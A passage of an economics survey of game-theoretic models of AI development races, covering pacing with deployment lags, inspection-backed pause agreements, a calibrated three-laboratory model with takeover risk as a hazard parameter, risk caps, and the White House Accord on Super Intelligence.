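Leaders have another reason to slow down if the hazard is a pure exponential, proportional to e^(bD), where D is the gap. In a race D grows at 1 − g, so the hazard grows at rate κ = b(1 − g). Far above the threshold, a race is worth roughly the current profit divided by the hazard. One more unit of capability multiplies a leader's profit by e^α and the hazard by e^b, so the leader would rather pause if b is greater than α, or equivalently if κ is greater than (1 − g)α.

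With the same α, β, r and g, a hazard with κ = 2 that is 0.4 just above the threshold has an effective hazard of about 0.85. That would be in the middle range if the theorem applied, but it doesn't, because κ is above (1 − g)α = 1. A leader facing a rival that always races would prefer to pause once the hazard passed about 2.3, so always racing is not an equilibrium here, although the theorem's cutoffs would allow it. Even so, a race from the threshold has a 61 percent chance of ending in catastrophe before the hazard gets that high. Whether the developers would pace is unknown, because Fudenberg and Koh have not worked out the equilibria for this case.

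### When rivals see only released models

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival learns about the capability only when it is deployed, and only deployed capabilities earn profits or create danger. A developer that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. Even if the rival races from then on, the first developer keeps this lead until catastrophe ends both businesses.

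Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, while above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, there is a longest lag at which pacing can survive. The paper's formula gives the following limits for the example's parameters when the hazard is constant above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing (units of time) |
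|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | No limit |

Lower danger makes pacing more fragile here too, because a developer that secretly races has less to fear from the race it starts. A shorter lag never makes pacing harder, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, where faster news could undermine a joint stop and developers could not punish a rival by speeding up again. This version uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, and joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

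Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the lag. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November, and proposes laws to limit the speed of AI development. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Without evaluators, withholding capabilities would lengthen the lag and make secret racing more attractive. The model leaves out the danger from unreleased systems like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

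### How long a pause between countries can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines whether two rival countries could agree to pause together. In Gan's game, a developer that resumes after a pause goes faster than before because its computing power has kept growing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's game it goes no faster.

The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by borrowing ideas from the leader, which closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. Borrowing accounts for 81 percent of its initial progress. If the leader halts, the follower gains less from borrowing as it gets closer. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a, with a borrowing rate δ, a gap of G would initially shrink at a rate of a + δG and would close after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. In the model, the follower's research accelerates, and Gan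 calibrates it so that the follower catches up in 12 months, twice its original lag.

The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead, but other kinds of unilateral restraint can increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a monthly ceiling on the leader's hazard lowers the probability that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, ignoring the follower, but raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent when the follower races. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of the climb, where systems are most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous systems.

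A joint pause keeps the gap between the leader and the follower fixed, but the time needed to close it shrinks. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The later in the pause the follower secretly restarts, the less time it needs to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (chance of detection per month) | Can the agreement hold? |
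|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.7% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 6.7% | No |

The last two columns come from a game between the governments. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each before monitoring costs, and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that breaks out unanswered gets 3.2, while one that waits as its rival advances gets 0.6. Inspectors detect a secret programme at a rate of m a month. If they find it within the w months before it catches up, the other country restarts and both get the value of a race. Restraint is at least as good as breaking out when

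2.5 ≥ 3.2·e^(−mw) + 1·(1 − e^(−mw))

e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2

m ≥ 0.383/w

Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from restraint, so m can be at most 0.0556. The minimum rate needed for deterrence reaches this maximum when w is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9, after which no amount of monitoring is both enough to deter a breakout and worth its cost. Before then, the minimum rate gives only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching one would need more monitoring, and the agreement would end earlier.

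Gan describes the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrative, and the date is sensitive to both.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
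| The follower keeps pace by its own research alone | Never holds |

Gan makes two further assumptions that favour a long agreement: inspectors' findings are always true, and the leader would need 12 months to complete a secret breakout, however much its computing power has grown. If that time also shrank as the leader's computing power grew, the agreement would hold only until month 12.4. On the other hand, Gan treats a breakout as decisive as soon as the follower passes the frozen frontier. In his simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6, so a government that cared only about who finished first would have less reason to fear a breakout by the follower. Gan also solves the game separately at each review date, and modelling repeated renewals might make cooperation easier. As in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, mutual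 racing remains an equilibrium even when the agreement can hold.

An agreement that held for 24 months would lower the global catastrophe probability from 80 to 7 percent, but only if the first country to finish also ended the danger from the other's systems. If each country's danger continued until its own programme was complete, the probability would fall only from 99 to 79 percent.

The game also assumes a less dangerous race than the simulation does. In the game, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent under mutual restraint and 40 percent in a race. In Gan's simulation of a full 36-month pause, the probabilities are 2.3 and 80 percent. With the simulated risks, a race at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research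 has made a race more survivable, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

If Gan instead assumes full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the threat to race in response to a breach is credible from the start, but restraint is worth so little that the agreement can hold for only 0.1 months. Lower danger weakens restraint here, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game. But higher danger doesn't reliably strengthen it when the only punishment for breaking an agreement is a race the other side would be too afraid to join.

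## Putting numbers on a race: a calibrated model of three AI laboratories

The scenario behind Gan's pause agreements can also describe a race inside one country. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan applies it to three competing AI laboratories and compares their speed with the speed they would choose under a common rule that set the same pace for all of them. Unlike the developers in the earlier stopping games, who chose how far to go, the labs choose only how fast to reach a fixed endpoint.

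### Where the inputs come from

The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The proposals concern a takeoff period that begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI dominates the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to around 40 percent. The example has three leading companies.

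The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example", as the conclusions of imaginary risk assessors, and did not derive them. It says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan's results therefore follow from one group's illustrative judgements.

Gan uses the 40 percent figure to work out how productive safety research is. He treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues and computing power stands still. If safety knowledge grows by σ a month, the pause multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12σ). It also adds about 0.018 of cumulative hazard, which is small because the first systems aren't very dangerous. A 40 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.511, so

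0.018 + 1.386·e^(−12σ) = 0.511

σ ≈ 0.086

This is the source of the 0.086 a month in Gan's other papers. The estimate probably overstates the benefit of delay. The AI Futures Project expects its regime to give companies reasons to choose safer designs and withdraw models that misbehave, as well as more time. If those measures account for part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, a month of waiting reduces risk by less than Gan assumes.

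### A hazard that rises faster than exponentially

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Gan assumes that at full speed the hazard per unit of capability is 0.381·e^(2.197F). The exponent is 2 ln 3, so the exponential term equals 3 at the halfway point and 9 at the end. Adding up the hazard over the whole range gives

Λ = ∫₀¹ 0.381·e^(2.197F) dF

Λ = (0.381/2.197) · (9 − 1) ≈ 1.386

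The total hazard is ln 4, which corresponds to the 75 percent probability. The first half of the range contributes 0.173 × (3 − 1) ≈ 0.35 and the second half 0.173 × (9 − 3) ≈ 1.04, so three quarters of the danger is in the second half, a proportion Gan chose himself.

The hazard per month rises faster than exponentially because progress also accelerates. Computing power doubles every six months, and by the end AI makes research ten times as fast as it was at the start with the same computing power. The frontier takes 15.1 months to reach the halfway point and 2.9 months to cover the rest, so three quarters of the danger falls in those last 2.9 months.

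The hazard rate climbs from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. Gan's formulas imply that its growth rate κ is about 0.11 a month at the start, when the hazard doubles every six months, and 1.6 a month at the end, when it doubles every 13 days. A modeller who fitted a constant κ to the first year would predict a final hazard of about 0.10 a month, a twelfth of the scenario's figure.

### What a month of delay buys

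Each lab chooses the share x of its computing power that goes into making AI more capable, and keeps that share throughout. Safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. As in Gan's pause game, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so at a constant share, research speed doubles every year as computing power grows.

The finish requires a fixed amount of research, after allowing for the help that better AI gives. The amount a lab accumulates by month T is proportional to √x·(2^(T/12) − 1), and it must equal what a full-speed lab with x = 0.5 accumulates in 18 months:

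√x · (2^(T/12) − 1) = √0.5 · (2^1.5 − 1)

T = 12·log₂(1 + 1.83·√(0.5/x))

Halving the research share to 25 percent delays the finish only from month 18 to month 22. Even a tenfold cut to 5 percent delays it only to month 33, because a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each level.

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the fall in cumulative hazard for each month that slower research delays the finish. At a 50 percent share, each month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure, so V is about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. If all three labs finished a month later, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. V is much lower on slow paths, where little danger is left to remove.

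### The hurdle for slowing down

A lab's payoff is

payoff = survival probability · e^(−rT) · (B + 3B · chance of winning)

B is what the lab is worth if it finishes without winning, and 3B is the prize for commercial leadership. The discount rate r is 0.25 percent a month. A catastrophe caused by any of the three labs reduces every lab's payoff to zero.

A lab's chance of winning depends on how far ahead of its rivals it finishes. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^η, where η is the contest sensitivity. Gan sets η at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by 2.5. A lab that finishes a year before both of its rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

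Suppose that the labs are level and one considers finishing a month later on its own. Its chance of winning is one third, so its payoff if it survives is 2B. The delay lowers that chance by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of its payoff. Discounting costs another 0.25 percent. In return, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by V/3, because each lab produces a third of it. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if

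V/3 ≥ 2.5% + 0.25%

V ≥ 8.25%

A common rule delays all three labs at once, so no lab's chance of winning changes and the hazard falls by the full V. Delay is then worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25 percent. Two intermediate cases help separate the causes of racing. In one, a lottery awards the prize regardless of speed. In the other, speed still helps a lab win, but each lab counts the danger it poses to all three, as it might under a liability rule.

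| Who chooses the speed | Lowest V that justifies delay (per month) | Research share | Months to the finish | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing labs that count the harm to all three | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Separate labs, prize by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe relative to the common rule. But the common rule requires labs to nearly stop capability research and finish more than four years late, which would be hard to sustain while a foreign rival kept going. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. If the rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best common share is 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. Such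 a rule removes only 28 of the 69 points.

One of the AI Futures Project's proposals is about this size. It would require companies to devote 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to published safety research. That leaves 5 percent for capability research, and the group assumes that spillovers from the safety work would contribute as much as another 5 percent. At a combined 10 percent, Gan's labs would finish after 28 months. The risk at that speed is 52 percent when labs devote the usual 5 percent to safety, so it would be lower with the proposal's 25 percent.

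The 6 percent risk under the common rule also depends on a low discount rate of 3 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, delay would have to save 0.83 percent a month to be worthwhile, and coordinated labs would accept a risk of about 13 percent. Like the coordinated stop, the rule counts only the labs' own payoffs.

### The contest or the shared hazard

Labs race partly because speed helps them win the prize and partly because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Gan measures how much each cause contributes by removing one and then the other, and the result depends on which one is removed first.

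Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, and making the labs count the shared hazard then lowers it to 6 percent. In this order, the contest accounts for 91 percent of the 69-point gap. In the opposite order, making the labs count the shared hazard lowers the risk from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest closes the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

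The order of removal matters because the causes multiply each other. A one-month head start is worth 2.5 percent of a lab's payoff, but the lab counts only a third of the benefit of a joint delay, so the contest adds 7.5 percent to the hurdle. Without the shared hazard problem, it would add only 2.5 percent. The claim that competition for the prize explains over 90 percent of the risk from racing is therefore incomplete without the order of removal. Policymakers may find it more useful to know that fixing either problem alone lowers the risk by 63 or 42 percentage points, depending on which is fixed.

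### More labs, or one that holds back

Adding labs raises each one's hurdle, because a lab has more rivals to beat and produces a smaller share of the danger.

| Number of labs | Lowest V that justifies delay (per month) | Research share | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% |

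A single lab behaves like three labs under a common rule. Adding a second lab causes the largest increase, as in the score contest, but the third adds another 22 points. With four or more labs, capability research takes everything except the 5 percent for safety, so they can't go any faster.

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at any given speed is the same regardless of the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, the hurdle peaks at 8.3 percent with three labs and is slightly lower with four or five. Each lab may then slow down a little as others enter, but Gan finds that the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

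If one of the three labs cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06 percent, it nearly drops out of the contest, and each rival's chance of winning rises to about one half. A month's head start is then worth 2.25 percent of a rival's payoff instead of 2.5, so the rivals' hurdle falls from about 8.3 to 7.5 percent. They cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry's risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction that would result if all three labs were held to 0.06 percent. Most of the drop comes directly from the one lab's slowdown. Even if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to 61 percent, because the slowdown nearly eliminates that lab's third of the danger.

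Gan shows that a small cut by one lab makes its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than 3B and speed up if it is worth less. In his three-lab scenario, the prize is worth exactly 3B. That scenario also leaves out borrowing between labs, which made a cap on the leader backfire in his two-country scenario.

### When every lab publishes its findings

According to Gan, ideal open source would slow the labs as much as a common rule. Under ideal open source, every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all three work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead. If one lab increases its research, it brings everyone's finish forward by a third as much as if all three had done so, and it adds a third as much to the hazard. The lab therefore compares V/3 with r/3, which is the same as comparing V with r.

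When each lab has its own frontier, a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but adds only a third as much to the industry's hazard as all three would by speeding up together. Removing the prize without sharing the findings therefore leaves a 12 percent risk instead of 6 percent.

The AI Futures Project uses similar reasoning. It wants companies to publish what they do with the computing power reserved for safety, because a company that used it for capability research would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. Regulators would therefore have less need to judge what counts as safety research.

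Real publication would fall short of the ideal because a delay of some months and private research would each restore part of the head start. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model. The AI Futures Project thinks that making all research public is better suited to an international agreement than to a decision by the United States alone. Gan's result also assumes that only the three labs use what they publish. The result is a reasonable argument for sharing among labs that all stand to lose from a catastrophe, but a weak one for giving everyone the weights of dangerous models.

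### Safety effort and the White House Accord

Gan fixes each lab's safety research at 5 percent. He has to impose this share because a lab's payoff doesn't include customers' payments during the takeoff, so a lab free to choose would move all its customers' computing power into safety. He raises the share for every lab to see what more safety effort would achieve.

| Share for safety research | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under the common rule |
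|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% (the limit) | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Racing labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. They respond similarly when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would be 63 percent at the old speed, but the labs speed up and the risk is 66 percent. In Gan's calculations, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain from more productive research.

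In the score contest, by contrast, halving the starting hazard raised the total risk, because the developers went further. Gan's labs all stop at the same endpoint and can respond only by going faster, up to the limit of their computing power. Whether safety work lowers the risk of a race may therefore depend on whether capability has a natural endpoint.

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed this one-page voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory commits to having internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results.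 Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or single testing method.

The companies met officials again on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of these steps limits the pace of development.

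Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because a lab that complies still gains as much from finishing early. This follows almost directly from his assumption that audits can affect only safety effort. The table is more informative, since it shows that even if the audits somehow led every lab to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the risk would still be 53.6 percent.

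The accord's auditors could shorten the lag before rivals notice a secret acceleration, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game. Gan's model excludes this benefit because his labs choose a speed once and never respond to each other. To shorten the lag, the auditors would have to check how labs use their computing power as well as how their models behave.

Competition law is another obstacle to an agreement on speed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that even the signatories' regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. A government-imposed limit would probably carry less legal risk for the companies than one they negotiated among themselves.

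### The racing speed is an assumption

Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then solves for the contest sensitivity that makes 50 percent an equilibrium, so the 50 percent is not a prediction of the model. Discounting and the shared hazard explain 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25 percent hurdle. The calibration assigns the other 7.5 points to the contest because the model includes nothing else that could explain them. The fit also cannot separate the sensitivity of the contest from the size of the prize, since a more sensitive contest for a smaller prize would fit equally well.

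An independent estimate of η would turn the exercise into a prediction. Researchers might get one from the business a lab gains by releasing a stronger model months before its rivals. If η were half as large, the labs would choose a research share of 8 percent and run a 49 percent risk. If it were twice as large, they would choose 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk.

The same problem affects Gan's main test, which lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent. Racing then carries that 25 percent risk, compared with 3.8 percent under the common rule. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

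But Gan keeps the racing share at 50 percent in this test. V falls to 1.7 percent a month, and η has to fall from 0.075 to about 0.01 to match, which means a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by only 1.12 instead of 2.5. It is hard to see why a less dangerous technology should have a less competitive market. If η stays at 0.075, the hurdle is still 8.3 percent while V is at most about 2.2 percent, so the labs race at the 95 percent limit, with a risk of about 29 percent.

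For some inputs, no value of η makes 50 percent an equilibrium.

| Input | Value in the scenario | Where the calibration fails |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability at full speed | 75% | Below about 11.8% |
| Length of a full-speed takeoff | 18 months | Below about 13 months |
| Probability after the 12-month pause | 40% | Above about 49% |
| State hazard's share of the total | 50% | Above about 79% |

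The first limit follows because V at a given speed is proportional to the cumulative hazard. V at 50 percent research falls to 0.75 percent when the cumulative hazard is 1.386 × 0.75/8.25 ≈ 0.126, which corresponds to an 11.8 percent probability of catastrophe. Below that, labs would go faster than 50 percent even if a lottery awarded the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, though these aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff. At about 4 percent, even the common rule would be a 50 percent share, and racing at the 95 percent limit would add only about one percentage point to the risk.

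The limit on the length of the takeoff is more troubling, because Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasts for this period have medians between 9 and 18 months. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a lab that slows down spends its extra time under a higher hazard. In a nine-month takeoff, V peaks at a 16 percent research share, then falls. A lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would then do better by slowing almost to zero or going as fast as possible. With η held at 0.075, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff race at the 95 percent limit, at a risk of 77 or 79 percent.

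The remaining doubt concerns the 40 percent target. The calibration also fails if extra time alone would lower the risk only halfway from 75 to 40 percent, to about 57 percent. When the calibration fails, Gan keeps η at its original value and finds that the labs race at the limit. These failures are therefore evidence against the 50 percent assumption and give no reason to expect a slower race.

### Capping the hazard itself

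Rules on computing power limit danger only indirectly. The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the danger itself, for example at 1 percent existential risk per company per month. It admits that this is enormously high compared with aviation, where the American regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines whether labs could stay under a similar cap and finish no more than a year late. He caps the industry's hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent per lab. If the labs develop at full speed, the hazard exceeds the cap after 13 months.

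Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the most advanced system would by itself be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the cap. Reducing it to the cap takes ln 57 ≈ 4.05 units of safety knowledge, enough to halve the hazard nearly six times. Going more slowly or pausing can bring a lab within the cap only if the time also produces enough knowledge.

Gan assumes that half of the usual growth in knowledge needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half rises with the square root of the safety share. Putting everything into safety multiplies the usual 5 percent share by 20, so learning runs at 0.5 + 0.5·√20 ≈ 2.74 times the usual 0.086 a month:

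minimum time = 4.05 / (0.086 × 2.74) ≈ 17.2 months

The deadline allows 30 months, so both promises can hold only if safety research is at least 17.2/30 ≈ 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 57 percent, safety research would use all the computing power and leave none for development. Gan therefore tests a policy in which the labs spend the first year entirely on safety and then repeat the full-speed path. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety research. This policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as he assumes. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, but customers get no service for 30 months.

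The risk is low because the industry learns first. An industry that ran at the cap for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, so a monthly cap also needs a limit on the total.

A cap of exactly 1 percent per company would require a 94-fold cut in the hazard and at least 19.3 months of learning. Because knowledge lowers the hazard exponentially, halving any cap adds only about three months. Halving the productivity of safety research, however, doubles the minimum time. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the 1 percent cap would require a 20-fold cut and at least 12.6 months.

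Enforcing a cap also requires someone to measure the hazard. The AI Futures Project wants outside assessors with employee-level access to do this, but notes that METR's existing risk assessment contains no quantitative estimates. Auditors could check shares of computing power sooner, although the risk under a rule based on those shares would still depend on how productive safety research turned out to be.

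## Models in which catastrophe can strike only at the finish

A cap on the monthly hazard makes sense only if danger builds up during development. Many models of AI races have no hazard rate, and nothing can go wrong until someone finishes or deploys the technology. A single draw then decides between success and catastrophe. These models are a useful check on the hazard-rate results, because a conclusion that holds in both kinds of model probably doesn't depend on how the danger is spread over time.

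### Trading safety for speed

The best-known of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − E, where E is the enmity between teams, so at E = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

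Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − (1 − E)s, or E·s. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

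E·s/μ = 1/n

s = μ/(E·n)

The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(E·n), or zero if μ is at least E·n.

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − E)s. The second team therefore lets the leader win only if s is at most Δ/E. This is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, and it is almost zero in a close race.

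In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and stronger teams choose more safety. The formulas give the following disaster probabilities at μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest here when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. Either of the other two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams and both μ and E at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if everyone knows everything. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. At μ = 4 and E = 0.5, when each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7 percent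 with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

The model uses a single random draw to decide whether catastrophe occurs, with odds that depend on the winner's precautions, instead of a hazard that grows over time. No team can stop, but any team can eliminate its risk by accepting a lower score. A single team would do so, and so would teams that coordinated, since cutting safety together improves nobody's chances of winning. Racing therefore accounts for all of the risk, whether the comparison is with a single team or with coordinated teams. This conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions, which exclude technologies that are dangerous however carefully people build them.

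### Knowing how strong the rival is

In that model the better score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and a state's chance of winning depends on the difference between their scores in the same way that market share does in the score contest, with a parameter called decisiveness, d, in place of the contest weight. At d = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. As d grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

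Whether public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge depends on how much luck matters. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but they cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, a small cut in safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so the second effect is weak and public knowledge is safer. In an example with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness exceeds about 6. The difference disappears again as decisiveness grows without limit, and the risk in both cases approaches about 49 percent.

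Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4. Public knowledge of the true gap might have prevented that rush. But the launch of Sputnik publicly revealed a close race and sped it up. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but we can't infer from them how decisive an AI race is.

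This information differs from the news that a rival has stopped in Fudenberg and Koh's game. Inspectors who check whether a rival has stopped would probably also learn how capable it is, so a monitoring agreement could have both effects.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, since a real race involves many tests by both sides. At an enmity of 0.9, if the two states' safety levels count equally and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each state's safety falls to 55 percent of its previous level, unless it was already at the maximum. Safety falls because a state's precautions now partly benefit its rival when the rival wins. In the limit of high decisiveness, this raises the risk from 20 to 56 percent.

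### More firms, or richer ones

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does.

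Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer of them than this, and to lose when there are more. They race even when they expect to lose because, according to a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

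A simplified race, which is not their own model, shows why the sign changes there. Each of n firms spends a share x of its resources R on speed and reaches AGI at the rate R·x. If it gets there first, the chance of doom is also x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm 1. An arrival by one firm is therefore worth (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x, to that firm, and it earns this at the rate R·x(1 − 2x). Raising x changes that rate by R(1 − 4x) per unit of x. But finishing also ends the race, so the firm gives up whatever the race was still worth to it, U. It adds speed until

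1 − 4x = U

With n identical firms and a discount rate r,

U = R·x·(1 − (n + 1)x) / (r + n·R·x)

With three firms, x is 25 percent and U is zero. With fewer firms, U is positive, and extra resources raise it by bringing the expected gain closer. Firms then have more to lose by rushing, so they spend a larger share on safety. With more than three firms, U is negative, and extra resources lower it further by bringing the expected loss closer, so firms shift towards speed.

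| Number of firms | Chance of doom when R equals the discount rate | Chance of doom with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% |

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also raises the risk, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. If the two richer firms' combined resources were divided among five, the chance of doom would rise from 21.4 to 27.8 percent. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry of two firms and lower it in an industry of five. The critical number of firms is three only because a firm's loss from doom is assumed to equal the value of the prize. If the prize were worth three times as much, the critical number would be five.

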